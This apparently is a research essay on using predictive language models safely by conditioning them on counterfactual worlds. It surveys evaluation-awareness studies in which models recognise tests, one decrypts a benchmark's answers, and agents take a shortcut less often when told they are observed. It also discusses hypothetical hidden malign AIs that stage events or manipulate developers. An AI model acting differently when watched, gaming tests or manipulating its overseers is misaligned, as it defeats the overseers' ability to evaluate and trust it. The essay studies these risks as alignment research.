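Users might even describe a method superficially and add announcements that it works. If the predictor assigns the method some intermediate probability of success, the announcements should raise that probability. If it assigns a probability of zero, the announcements are evidence that the developers have made a mistake or that something is manipulating the developers. Hubinger and colleagues didn't think anyone had a good enough idea of how to align powerful AI agents for this to be the primary approach.

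The backstop is more useful when added to an AI-free condition. For instance, it could help if the model predicts another predictor, which predicts another, until the chain ends in a future AI that acts on its own goals. How people had built that last AI would then matter a great deal. But even an aligned AI could contribute to self-fulfilling predictions, so the backstop doesn't justify trying less hard to keep AI out.

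### Two ways to predict the past

Unlike asking about a future disaster, asking about the past helps with both dangerous authors and self-fulfilling predictions, as long as the model treats the period as over. Powerful AI was less likely to exist then, and a prediction can't change what has already happened. A model that mistakenly placed itself in the past might still select its answers for their effects.

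One method is to train a model only on text from before a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff, and ask it about the years between that date and its construction. Suppose developers in 2026 train a model on text up to 2018 and ask for research dated 2023. Because the training data contains nothing after 2018, users can invent events in 2020 without contradicting it.

Describing a counterfactual past also allows the use of hindsight. Lucassen and Hubinger suggest describing a past in which researchers chose a plan that they overlooked in reality but that would obviously have worked. It helps if the real choice depended on accidents, because the alternative is then not very improbable. Suppose a laboratory abandoned a promising project in 2019 only because its leader fell ill. A prompt in which the leader stayed healthy would need just one small change to history.

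Hubinger and colleagues think this method gives some assurance that knowledge of what really happened won't bias the model. But developers have to give up all their recent data, and users can ask about only a few years. They suggest assembling datasets now that are large and rich enough to train models far into the future. Developers train vintage models only on text from before a historical date, which moves the cutoff back much further, though Jermyn suspected too little text exists from before the internet.

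The alternative is to train on all available data and ask about a past that contradicts it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of prompting a model trained on data up to 2022 with a report of a nuclear war in 2020. The training data would include ordinary news stories from 2021, some from cities that the war should have destroyed. The user wants a prediction of what would have followed the war, despite those stories. The model could instead treat the report as fiction, infer that a deceptive superintelligence had manipulated the past, or drift back towards the 2021 in its training data. Patient Research carries the same risk, because its ban begins in 2000.

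Hubinger and colleagues consider the method very promising if models handle such prompts well. Users could choose conditions that make AI unlikely from an early date and then let the predicted history run for a long time. This could yield much deeper research than a history of only a few years.

They propose testing this by changing the number of spatial dimensions to seven in a passage from an electromagnetism textbook and having the model continue it. The model might write science fiction, reproduce the original book, or write correct physics for seven dimensions. To make predictions from a rewritten past, a model would have to do the equivalent of the third and work out what follows from the change. Developers could also remove text that contradicts the rewritten past before training, so that the model has no record of the real 2021, but the model might then learn to predict the effects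 of the filtering.

### Leaving the answer unread

The last design allows AI in the predicted world and removes only the influence of the predictor's own answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, called it a counterfactual oracle, an oracle being an AI that does nothing but answer questions. Their oracle is an agent that seeks reward, and it usually gets none: the system shuts it down, and people then read its answer. Occasionally, a random draw causes an "erasure". Nobody ever reads that answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. The reward is

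R = I × S(F, o)

Here o is the oracle's answer, F is the quantity it forecasts, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², meaning that the oracle gets the highest expected score by giving the expected value of F. Since the oracle can get a nonzero score only after an erasure, its best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer.

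Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, each company earned a fixed amount between 0 and 25. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network learned only from erasures, the cases where nobody saw the forecast. As intended, its error fell to zero on unseen forecasts but not on public ones. An oracle rewarded for accurate public forecasts could have forecast 10.5 for the same company, which would then have earned exactly 10.5.

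*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the result causally. The oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world, where people read its answer, because nothing that happens there affects its reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so nobody has to discard real answers.

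The original design only allows questions whose answers an automatic system can score after an erasure. To score an answer about whether a medical treatment works, for example, somebody has to test the treatment even though nobody has read the answer.

Hubinger and colleagues adapt the random draw for use in a prompt. People would commit in advance to consult a quantum random number generator before looking at the predictor's output, and to ignore the output if a certain number came up. The prompt would then contain evidence that the number came up. If people really have made this commitment, they have an innocent reason to ignore a powerful predictor, and no deceptive AI could have influenced a truly random number.

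But the prompt can only report that a draw was random, not ensure that it was. An AI might have hacked the generator, or fooled people into thinking they were using one, and the predictor has to take this explanation more seriously when the winning number is less likely. The people in the predicted world would also see an event that is very unlikely in reality but certain in a simulation set up to produce it. If they concluded they were being simulated, they might stop behaving like ordinary researchers.

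Hubinger and colleagues consider other predictors the more serious problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke had already noticed a small version of it. If people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's best answer depends on the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke could forbid the second question, but a prompt can't impose that rule on everyone in the predicted world, so the bank in the earlier example could still use its own predictor. The draw also doesn't stop malign AIs from writing the predicted text.

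## How improbable can a condition be before the model infers a hidden AI?

A ban on chips or a sudden change in culture would make AI less likely, but reports of either would be surprising, and a good predictor has to weigh every explanation for a surprising report. One explanation is a hidden AI, a malign AI that arranged the event or faked the reports and stayed out of sight. This explanation gains ground as the event becomes less likely to happen on its own. Bayes' rule gives the exact amount, using three probabilities:

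- n is the probability, before anyone adds the condition, that the predicted world has no hidden AI.
- c is the probability that the condition would come about in a world without a hidden AI.
- s is the probability that it would come about in a world with one, usually because the AI staged it.

Once the prompt includes the condition, the probability that the predicted world is free of hidden AI is

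nc / (nc + (1 − n)s)

Suppose n is 0.99 and a hidden AI would be certain to stage the condition, so s is 1. Out of 10,000 possible worlds, 100 have a hidden AI, and the condition holds in all 100. The other 9,900 have none, and the condition holds in only some of them:

| c | Worlds without a hidden AI where the condition holds | Worlds with one | Probability of no hidden AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 990 | 100 | about 0.91 |
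| 0.01 | 99 | 100 | about 0.50 |
| 0.001 | about 10 | 100 | about 0.09 |

Here c and s describe the reported event, not the exact wording of the prompt. Any particular 500-word news story is extremely improbable whether or not an AI is behind it, so the improbability of the wording would appear in both and cancel out.

The value of c also covers every way the event could have come about without a hidden AI, including ways the user hasn't thought of. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a solution to AI alignment appearing today. That would be very strange in the world as we know it, but the model could infer a world where alignment research is further along, which would limit how improbable the condition can get.

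### The floor

The human and AI explanations are equally likely when c equals s × (1 − n)/n. With the numbers above, that is 1 in 99, which is roughly the model's prior probability of a hidden AI. Hubinger and colleagues treat this prior as a floor for the condition's probability. Below it, the model is more likely than not to predict text from a world that a hidden AI controls.

Most users would want to be much more than 50% sure that the world has no hidden AI. To be 95% sure, they would need a condition with a probability of at least 19%. They could never be more than 99% sure, because even a condition that was certain to hold would leave the model's 1% prior for a hidden AI unchanged. But if that prior were 1 in 10,000, a condition with a probability of 1% would still leave them 99% sure.

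A lot therefore depends on n. The AI models that companies sell in 2026 don't lower n, since a hidden AI has to be malign, undetected and able to stage events in the world. But Hubinger and colleagues thought that by the time anyone had such a powerful predictor, uncertainty about what other laboratories were doing could be enough to make the model's estimate of the chance of a hidden AI quite high. Asking about the past would raise n. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* also considers removing training text that makes a hidden AI seem likely, though this would make the model less capable.

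The floor on a condition's probability comes from AIs that might exist before the condition takes effect. A longer prediction also gives people in the predicted world time to build a new one, which is the danger a chip shortage is meant to reduce. Suppose a ten-year prediction has a 30% chance of including a newly built malign AI, and a disaster in the chip industry would cut that to 3%. With no condition, the chance of avoiding both existing and new malign AIs is 0.99 × 0.70, or 69%. Conditioning on a disaster with a probability of 10% raises that chance to 88%, but conditioning on one with a probability of 1% lowers it to 48%, even though both disasters prevent new AIs equally well.

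These probabilities are the model's estimates, and users may not know them. If users think a war has a 10% chance and the model's estimate is 0.1%, they will expect a 91% chance of a world without a hidden AI, but the chance will be 9%. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the model how likely a future event is before conditioning on it. They expect this to be much harder for events in an alternative present.

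Users can also raise the model's estimate of a hidden AI by accident. If people keep doing unusual things because a predictor advised them to, the world starts to look as if something is manipulating it. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as using up a "weirdness commons", because each strange action limits how strange later conditions can be before the model infers a hidden AI. They recommend choosing actions that look reasonable, and taking a few with broad effects rather than many with narrow ones.

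### When is it better to predict a plan than to carry it out?

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, which James Lucassen wrote under Hubinger's mentorship, compares two ways of using a plan for solving alignment. People could carry out the plan, which would succeed with probability c, or they could condition the model on the plan's success and copy the solution from the predicted text. The post assumes that s is 1, that one manipulated answer is fatal, and that a prediction without a hidden AI always supplies what people need.

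Under these assumptions, predicting is better whenever nc / (nc + 1 − n) is greater than c, which simplifies to c < 2 − 1/n. If n is 0.99, predicting is better than carrying out any plan whose chance of success is below about 99%. If n is 0.5 or lower, predicting is never better.

The comparison can favor taking very large risks. When n is 0.99, a plan with a 1% chance of success in reality has a 50% chance of success if the model predicts it instead, and a 50% chance of being a malign AI's output. Predicting the plan is worthwhile only if failing in reality would be as disastrous as getting the malign AI's output. It would be in the world Lucassen and Hubinger consider, where people who fail to solve alignment in time lose everything. If people could safely try again after the plan failed, the case for predicting it would be much weaker.

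The post also gives a rule for rejecting conditions. Never condition on an event whose probability is less than

odds(manipulative AI) × odds(success)

The first term, odds(manipulative AI), is the model's prior odds that a hidden AI exists, (1 − n)/n. The second, odds(success), is the odds of succeeding by some other strategy. Once the condition is in the prompt, the odds that the predicted world has no hidden AI are c ÷ odds(manipulative AI). The odds of success by predicting are at best equal to these, so they can exceed odds(success) only if c is greater than odds(manipulative AI) × odds(success).

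If n is 0.99, the odds of a manipulative AI are 1 to 99. If the alternative strategy has a 50% chance of success, its odds of success are 1 to 1, and the rule excludes conditions with a probability below about 1%. This limit rises to about 4% if the alternative has an 80% chance, and falls to about 0.1% if it has only a 10% chance. People with a poor alternative can therefore justify much less probable conditions.

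At the limit, predicting is no better than the alternative, so the rule identifies conditions to reject but doesn't show that the others are safe. Lucassen and Hubinger didn't expect anyone to need a condition close to the limit, and thought that using one would require extraordinary confidence in the forecasts.

The alternative strategy can be to stop making predictions and rely on what people have already learned. This becomes more attractive as they learn more. In Lucassen and Hubinger's example, people need an average of 35 years to solve alignment, and powerful AI arrives in an average of 25 years, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. If the two times are independent and normally distributed, people have about an 8% chance of finishing first.

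Suppose each prediction saves them ten years and has an independent 9% chance of coming from a hidden AI. One prediction raises their overall chance of success to 45%, and a second raises it to 76%. A third lowers it to 75%, because they would probably have finished in time without it.

### Splitting a plan into steps

The post then considers a plan with an easy step, which has a 90% chance of success, and a hard step, which has a 10% chance. The steps are independent, and people can predict or carry out either one. The post's formulas give these chances of overall success:

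| Method | n = 0.99 | n = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a world where both steps succeeded | 89.9% | 8.3% |
| Predict each step separately | 89.8% | 4.3% |
| Carry out the easy step and predict the hard one | 81.7% | 8.2% |
| Predict the easy step and carry out the hard one | 9.9% | 4.7% |
| Carry out both steps | 9.0% | 9.0% |

If n is 0.99, almost all the benefit comes from predicting the hard step. Predicting both steps together is slightly better than carrying out the easy step first, because the easy step has a 10% chance of failing in reality, but including it in the condition makes the predicted world only slightly less probable. Lucassen and Hubinger found this result strange. If n is 0.5, the risk of a hidden AI outweighs any benefit from predicting.

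When two steps are both hard, predicting them separately is much better than predicting them together. Suppose each has a 10% chance of success and n is 0.99. Predicting them together requires a condition with 1% probability, which gives a 50% chance of a world without a hidden AI. Predicting them separately requires two conditions with 10% probability each, and the chance that neither prediction involves a hidden AI is 0.91 × 0.91, or about 82%. Separate predictions work only if people can solve the two parts independently and combine the answers themselves.

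### Feeding answers back into the model

Some research problems can't easily be divided this way because each discovery depends on the one before. In *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (2022), Jermyn warned against telling the model that five years of predicted research already exists and then asking for five more, and the formula shows why.

Suppose the model thinks that, in a world without a hidden AI, five years of research would suddenly appear with probability 1%, and ten years with probability 0.01%. With n at 0.99 and s at 1, the chance that there is no hidden AI is 50% after a second prompt that includes the first five years of results, and 1% after a third prompt that adds the next five. The chance falls with each round because the human explanation becomes less likely, while a hidden AI that can stage anything explains ten years of research as well as it explains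 five.

Hubinger and colleagues note that the model should eventually infer, correctly, that a predictor like itself produced the research. But the model may not assign a high probability to such a predictor being aligned, so even this correct inference could be dangerous.

They conclude that the problem rules out most forms of factored cognition, in which a model works on pieces of a problem and passes its results to further runs. Training the model on those results would add another problem by giving it direct evidence that AIs write the text it predicts. People can still use one answer to choose the next question, provided the new condition is plausible and doesn't include years' worth of research appearing overnight.

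### Taking many samples

Running many short predictions in parallel avoids this compounding, but each prediction is another chance to get text from a hidden AI. If each of 100 samples has an independent 1% risk, the chance that at least one comes from a hidden AI is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the risk per sample is p, it takes about 1/p samples on average to get one from a hidden AI.

The total risk is much lower if the samples tend to be good or bad together. Suppose the model assigns a probability of either 0% or 100% to a hidden AI existing, and its users think there is a 1% chance that the figure is 100%. Either all 100 samples come from a hidden AI or none do, so the risk stays at 1% however many samples they take. Hubinger and colleagues suggest using similar conditions for every run to make this correlation more likely.

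But if the model itself thinks there is a 1% chance of a hidden AI, it may include one in some samples and leave it out of others. Lucassen and Hubinger point out that a hidden AI would benefit from keeping the model uncertain. By leaving no traces on the internet, it could make the samples less correlated without lowering the average probability the model assigns to the AI's existence. On average, one sample in a hundred would still be bad, but people taking many samples would be far more likely to get at least one bad sample.

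Users could also compare several answers and accept the majority answer. With three independent samples at a 1% risk each, the chance that two or more are bad is about 0.03%. However, Hubinger and colleagues warn that this helps only if producing a single bad answer isn't catastrophic. For example, the model might predict that a malign AI would try to hack the computers running the comparison.

### Would a hidden AI stage this history?

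The calculations so far assume s = 1, meaning that a hidden AI always anticipates the condition and makes it come true. With n at 0.99 and c at 0.01, reducing s from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of a world without a hidden AI from 0.50 to 0.91. Reducing s to 0.01 raises it to 0.99, its value before conditioning, because s then equals c and the condition is equally likely with or without a hidden AI. Hubinger and colleagues say that perfect staging is "clearly not fully true" and that the floor falls if a hidden AI is less reliable.

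Jermyn raised the same point in a comment on the strategy post and suggested exploiting it. Users could prepare ten conditions that would work equally well and choose one at random, so a hidden AI would have at most a 10% chance of staging the right one. There might even be a thousand weather patterns that would each push the predicted world's politics in a useful direction.

Lucassen replied that choosing a condition at random is no better than using a broader one. Suppose four useful events each have a probability of 1/8. They must be mutually exclusive, or a hidden AI could stage them all. If users pick one at random, c is 1/8 and s is 1/4, which doubles the odds of a hidden AI. If they instead condition on one of the four happening, without specifying which, c is 1/2 and s is 1, which also doubles the odds. Jermyn accepted the argument, although Lucassen wanted a proper proof before giving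 up on randomisation.

Lucassen's argument makes randomisation look unhelpful, but it doesn't show that s is close to 1. It assumes that the hidden AI would certainly stage one of the four events. If the AI didn't know or care about the list, the condition would be much weaker evidence of a hidden AI.

It isn't obvious why a hidden AI that already controls its world would make people do a thousand years of fake alignment research. Lucassen and Hubinger suggest that it might want influence outside its world. It might believe that it is in a simulation, or that people in other worlds will use a predictor to copy research from worlds like its own. If people elsewhere build an AI from its flawed designs, it gains influence over their world too, which might be well worth the thousand years.

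The commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* who suspected a deceptive AI behind Patient Research's odd history suggested a similar motive. Jermyn had guessed that a society that outlawed simulations would probably have a powerful religion that distrusted computers. The commenter suggested instead that an AI had taken over a few years earlier and was putting the world through "weird dances" so that we would simulate it and let it copy itself into our world.

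The commenter assumed that our own world is safe. If a future is very unlikely to follow from our present, more of its probability comes from worlds with a different past, and the commenter suspected that those worlds were almost always dangerous. The commenter also mentioned the Solomonoff prior, a theoretical rule that favours worlds with short descriptions and might therefore favour worlds under an AI's control. Jermyn replied that a language model learns its prior from its training data, and saw no reason for it to favour short descriptions. Jermyn also asked why staging would be more likely than people behaving oddly, and the commenter didn't answer.

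The commenter gave a reason to think c in the formula was small, but the answer to Jermyn's question also depends on s. Suppose the religion has a 0.1% chance of arising naturally and the model assigns a 1% prior to a hidden AI. Suppose also that one hidden AI in ten wants influence over other worlds, and that one in ten of those would stage this religion. Including the small chance that the religion arises anyway, s is about 0.011, and the human explanation is about nine times as likely as the AI one. If every hidden AI would stage the religion, the AI explanation is about ten times as likely as the human one.

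The value of s probably varies a lot between conditions. A hidden AI might want to ban AI research to prevent rivals, and it could do so by influencing a few governments. It is less clear how it could cause an earthquake in Taiwan, although it could fake the news reports. An earthquake may therefore be a safer condition than a ban, even if both are equally improbable. Publishing a condition also makes it easier for a hidden AI to anticipate. Public proposals have included chip bans and ruined factories since 2022, so a hidden AI in the predicted world could have read about them.

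No experiment has measured n, c or s in a language model. Hubinger and colleagues proposed tests that would come close to measuring them, such as telling a model that someone has built molecular nanotechnology and checking whether it attributes it to humans or AIs. Lucassen and Hubinger weren't sure that anyone could safely test a powerful model's prior for a hidden AI, since the test might produce a malign AI's output. Measuring the probability that a weaker model assigns to the words "written by an AI" should be much less risky.

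Real models may also depart from the formula. In Laubrock's experiment, the small base models responded too weakly to prompts stating how common AI authors were, and most of their post-trained versions responded too strongly. A model that responded as weakly to improbable conditions would infer a hidden AI less often than Bayes' rule implies, and one that responded too strongly would do so much more often than the calculated minimum.

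## Can the model tell that a present-day user wrote the prompt?

A surprising report may be the work of a hidden AI, or somebody may have invented it to get an answer out of a language model. The second explanation would be correct for every invented prompt in the proposal. A predictor trained on recent text has good reason to consider it, because the internet now contains many prompts and their outputs.

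Bayes' rule applies here as well. Suppose the model expects one newspaper report in 1,000 to have been invented as a prompt. Suppose also that one invented report in 100 describes a ban on chips, compared with one genuine report in 10,000. The odds that a report of a ban is a prompt are then about 1 to 10. If only one genuine report in a million describes a ban, the odds rise to about 10 to 1. Asking about the past makes a hidden AI less likely, but it doesn't make a present-day user less likely to have written the text.

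Hubinger and colleagues describe how a model that identifies its input as a prompt may predict the rest of the prompt. If the user supplies an invented newspaper from 1975 to get a physics paper, the model might add a second invented newspaper or a list of instructions, because a user writing a longer prompt could have typed those next. Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar when it continued a bare request for a poem instead of writing one. Even a model that predicts only what would appear on the internet could classify the text as probably part of a database of prompts.

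In such a database, an AI's reply usually comes next. The user would then get a prediction of a chatbot's reply after asking for a human author in an AI-free world. If the model predicts that it is that AI, almost any continuation counts as correct, because whatever it writes is what it would have written. Hubinger and colleagues think it would be very hard to guarantee anything about the model's behaviour then.

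They nevertheless consider a model's ability to recognize prompts a minor challenge. They expected companies to solve the problem for commercial reasons, because customers have no use for a model that only extends their prompts. Companies have solved the commercial version, but they did it by training chat models to answer questions as an AI assistant. Few customers need a model that accepts an invented history and predicts what people in that history would write, so companies may never build one.

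### Why fakes are easier to detect than to make

Hubinger and colleagues use RSA-2048 to illustrate how hard it is to hide a prompt's origin. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two primes. They published the number as a factoring challenge and kept the primes secret. Finding two primes that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can check 83 × 97 with a pencil. A computer can quickly check proposed factors of RSA-2048 too, but nobody has published the correct ones.

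Suppose a user writes a fake newspaper article from 2040 which reports that mathematicians have factored RSA-2048, and includes the two primes. A genuine article could include the correct primes, but the user can't find them, so any reader who multiplies the printed numbers will discover the fake. This is true even if the user is as capable as the reader, because checking the answer takes far less ability than finding it.

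No user needs to mention RSA-2048, and a predictor that produces one word at a time might not be able to do the multiplication. But more ordinary details can also reveal that a present-day user wrote the prompt. An invented newspaper from 1975 needs the right weekdays, prices, officeholders and turns of phrase. If it contains 40 such details and the writer gets each one right 98% of the time, it has only a 45% chance of containing no mistakes. One mistake can be enough to identify it as a prompt. If a phrase is 50 times as common in invented papers as in genuine ones, it raises the odds that the paper is a prompt from 1:10 to 5:1.

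Forging a document is sometimes easier than detecting the forgery. For example, a telegram enciphered with a one-time pad, a key of random letters used only once, looks exactly like random letters, so anybody can invent a convincing one. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that for some problems, producing an answer may be easier than checking it. But a forger has to get everything in the document right, so a few details that are easy to fake aren't enough.

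### Hide the prompt, or have the model answer it anyway?

To keep the predictor from detecting that its input is a prompt, developers could train a second model, a discriminator, to tell genuine documents from invented ones. Users would then write many candidate prompts and keep only those that the discriminator classifies as genuine. This works only if the discriminator is at least as good at spotting fakes as the predictor is, since otherwise the predictor may detect signs that the discriminator missed.

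Users could also leave out whatever they can't fake, such as a complete camera image from the future (an example from Hubinger and colleagues). The predictor then has to account for all the images that could have existed. But the omission may also be a clue that a present-day user wrote the prompt. A newspaper that announces the factors of RSA-2048 but never prints them looks odd, as does a long report with no details a reader could check. Labels giving dates and web addresses would help only if the model gave little weight to the possibility that users had invented those too.

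An AI might write fake documents with fewer contradictions than a person would. But the predictor might then recognise the AI's writing and continue as that AI, which defeats the purpose of the prompt. This worry was speculative in 2023, but Desai and colleagues found that the best models of 2026 can usually tell AI prose from human prose. Hubinger and colleagues suggest avoiding the fake document by conditioning on a discriminator's verdict, such as a statement that an image contains a dog. That removes the risk of contradictions inside the image, but a prompt made of verdicts does little to hide that somebody is using an AI system to ask a question.

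Hubinger and colleagues doubted that any way of hiding the prompt's origin would work. Users might leave out every detail that is easier to check than to fake, but they would have trouble knowing whether they had succeeded. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* similarly argues that RSA-2048 is only one of many possible checks, and that users can't feasibly deal with each one in a separate prompt.

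The other remedy is to have the model predict what its camera, the process that turned events into training text, would probably have recorded if the invented report had been genuine, even though the model can tell that it is answering a prompt.

Whether a model does this depends on which rule it learned from training. It might have learned to predict what would follow a text if that text had reached the training data, or to predict what follows in any stream of text, including one that a user is typing now. The two rules give the same predictions for genuine documents and differ only on an invented document, after training has ended. Hubinger and colleagues therefore see the second remedy as a question about inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. They were quite uncertain about the answer but thought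 the desired rule was plausible, since a capable model should easily understand that someone is asking it about a hypothetical case.

Developers can't easily train a model directly to treat false reports as true. To reward it for correctly predicting what follows an invented chip ban, they would need to know what would have followed. As a partial substitute, they could take reports of real events to which the model assigned a very low probability and reward it for predicting what happened next. This would teach the model that strange reports can be true, but not that it should treat false ones as true.

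Prompts in the training data make the second remedy harder. If the data includes a collection of prompts, a model that understands exactly how its training data was collected may still attribute an invented newspaper to that collection. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding evidence that the text comes from somewhere else, or removing prompts from the data.

### The model has to know that it isn't in the past

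Hiding the prompt's origin also conflicts with one of the reasons for asking about the past, which is to avoid self-fulfilling predictions. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this protection depends on the model knowing that it is not in the past itself. If it believed it was living in 1990, it might choose its forecast of a share price partly for the effect on investors that year. Those investors will never read the forecast, but the user would get a manipulative answer instead of an honest estimate.

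The two requirements aren't strictly contradictory. A historian can believe that a letter from 1990 is genuine and still know that it is 2026. In principle a predictor could do the same, and pre-training gives it plenty of experience with genuine old documents. In practice, though, a model that knows it is running in 2026 probably also knows that people in 2026 give language models invented documents, so it is less likely to be fooled the better it understands its own situation.

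The second remedy avoids this conflict because it lets the model know both facts. It is also the only remedy that doesn't become harder to apply as models get better at detecting fakes. Hubinger and colleagues note that when a model predicts a counterfactual world without AI, it shouldn't matter whether the model believes it is in that world. If nobody in the predicted world can read the model's answer, the answer has no influence there either way.

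### Evidence from models that recognise tests

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a large base model recognises that a historical document is invented and changes its continuation as a result. Researchers have done much more work on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, but that is a different task. Tests and real conversations both involve a present-day user, and the model only has to work out what that user wants. An invented newspaper is supposed to make the model predict text as if there were no user.

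*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the exchange served a real need, and the researchers chose the questions that worked best for each model. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's earlier ones.

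These scores measure how well the models can tell the difference when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would detect without being asked, and warn that the questions themselves may make a model suspicious. The trend is more informative for the proposal than any single score, because future models may correctly identify prompts that today's models misjudge.

The researchers also had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations. The verdicts still depended on which company's model had taken part in the original conversation. A user who turns a genuine article into a counterfactual one by rewriting its ending could leave similar traces of the original.

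GPT-5.4's answers also depended heavily on the question. On two sets of realistic coding and office tasks, it almost never classed the records as tests when asked about the motive behind them, but it usually did when asked about their origin. Perhaps it could treat a task as real work while also identifying it as part of a test, which is roughly what the second remedy requires. Or it may have interpreted the two questions differently.

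Base models, which suit the proposal best, also seem to represent the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", to find a direction that separates the two kinds of prompt in the internal activations of six open-weight models. When the researchers used this direction to sort real chats from questions in an honesty test, it scored above 0.7 on the same scale at the best layer of every model. In the Olmo-3 family, where they could examine each stage of training, the separation was already present in the base models and became clearer after fine-tuning on sample conversations.

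The honesty questions differ from everyday chats in subject and style, so some of this separation may reflect exam-like wording rather than the idea of being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that it suspected a test, and for the two Olmo base models the figure was at least 99.1%. A predictor might therefore classify a newspaper as a user's invention without writing anything that reveals it, so users would learn very little from the absence of a remark such as "this appears to be a prompt".

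Companies' own reports describe the same ability in their largest models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers "I think you're testing me" (Nolan, 2025). Li and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of tests in which it voiced such a suspicion rose from 20% to 80% during training. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted the test's answers. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rate of evaluation awareness significant and says the model doesn't always put it into words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions readers to weigh the absence of observed failures against its findings on evaluation awareness.

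Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested had affected its choices. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connected a belief about being tested to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card doesn't report how the choices changed or by how much.

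Some of the scenarios in these audits can be quite contrived, and those may be the easiest to recognise. *Evaluation Awareness*, a secondhand summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that clear cases of recognition in the earlier Mythos Preview model appeared mainly in the most extreme scenarios. Bayes' rule predicts the same pattern for invented histories, so a newspaper report of a modest export ban should arouse less suspicion than a report of a 2,000-year ban on computing.

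The source of the suspicion also matters. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between tasks that look like tests and surroundings that look like tests. If a task would look just as suspicious in real use, the test is still a fair guide to behaviour. Similarly, a report of a real earthquake in Taiwan would also be surprising, so surprise alone can't identify a fake. A suspicious model might also reject genuine documents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that on most of its safety tests, the Beam model voiced suspicion roughly as often as it did on ordinary users' prompts, so some of its suspicions were presumably false alarms.

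### Does recognising the setup change the answer?

If the second remedy works, recognising the prompt will do no harm. Evidence is mixed on whether recognition changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two studies. In one, stated awareness had little effect on what models did. In the other, only five of 25 models changed how much they complied noticeably when they seemed to be under observation.

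In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave agents a task with a tempting shortcut and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced the share of attempts in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but the share for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. This comparison used a single environment, and peralice, who ran the experiment in a couple of days, describes the findings as very tentative.

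Fable 5.2 is an assistant trained to act, and it may have behaved better because it expected somebody to judge it, a motive that a pure predictor lacks. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that knows how a situation came about will respond as if it didn't. A similar experiment could give a base model the same counterfactual newspaper with and without a line saying that a researcher invented it, and ask it to suppose that the newspaper was genuine. A model that had learned the rule that the second remedy needs would write much the same sequel in both cases.

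In the closest existing test with documents, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) asked text-davinci-002 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. The model often accepted an article dated before 2022 but rejected the same text when it was dated after 2022. A model that does this would also reject the true date of genuine news from after its training. It was also inconsistent, and might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when dated 2100. It missed obvious errors too, accepting a story about midterm elections in an odd-numbered year and one about snow in New York in July.

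In 2022, the model reacted to the date and overlooked contradictions that a careful reader would have caught. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that leading models in 2026 react much less to the date alone, at least when judging whether a human or an AI wrote a text. These models may be better at noticing the contradictions, which would make prompts harder to forge.

### When the predicted people notice

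Even if a predictor treats the condition as completely true, the people it predicts may work out that they are in a simulation. Any prediction of a world contains gaps and inconsistencies, and a researcher in that world might notice them. Hubinger and colleagues don't think the belief itself is dangerous, since some real people hold it and an accurate predictor should include them. The predictions go wrong when the predicted people get evidence that their real counterparts wouldn't have and start trying to influence the world outside the simulation.

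In one example, a company runs itself by having a model predict interviews with Bill Gates. The simulated Gates receives a series of detailed questions about a business he has never heard of. He might realise that someone is using his answers to run it, and it isn't clear what he would say next. This can happen even if the predicted world contains no inconsistencies, because the questions themselves reveal how his answers are being used.

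The predictor controls what its characters notice, so it could have them overlook the clues. But characters who never notice anything wrong may poorly imitate real researchers, whose work consists largely of noticing such things. Hubinger and colleagues recommend plausible conditions that give the characters no reason for suspicion. They add that the problem is easier to avoid when users write the condition as explicit text than when they set it by fine-tuning, because after fine-tuning they may not know what situation the characters are in.

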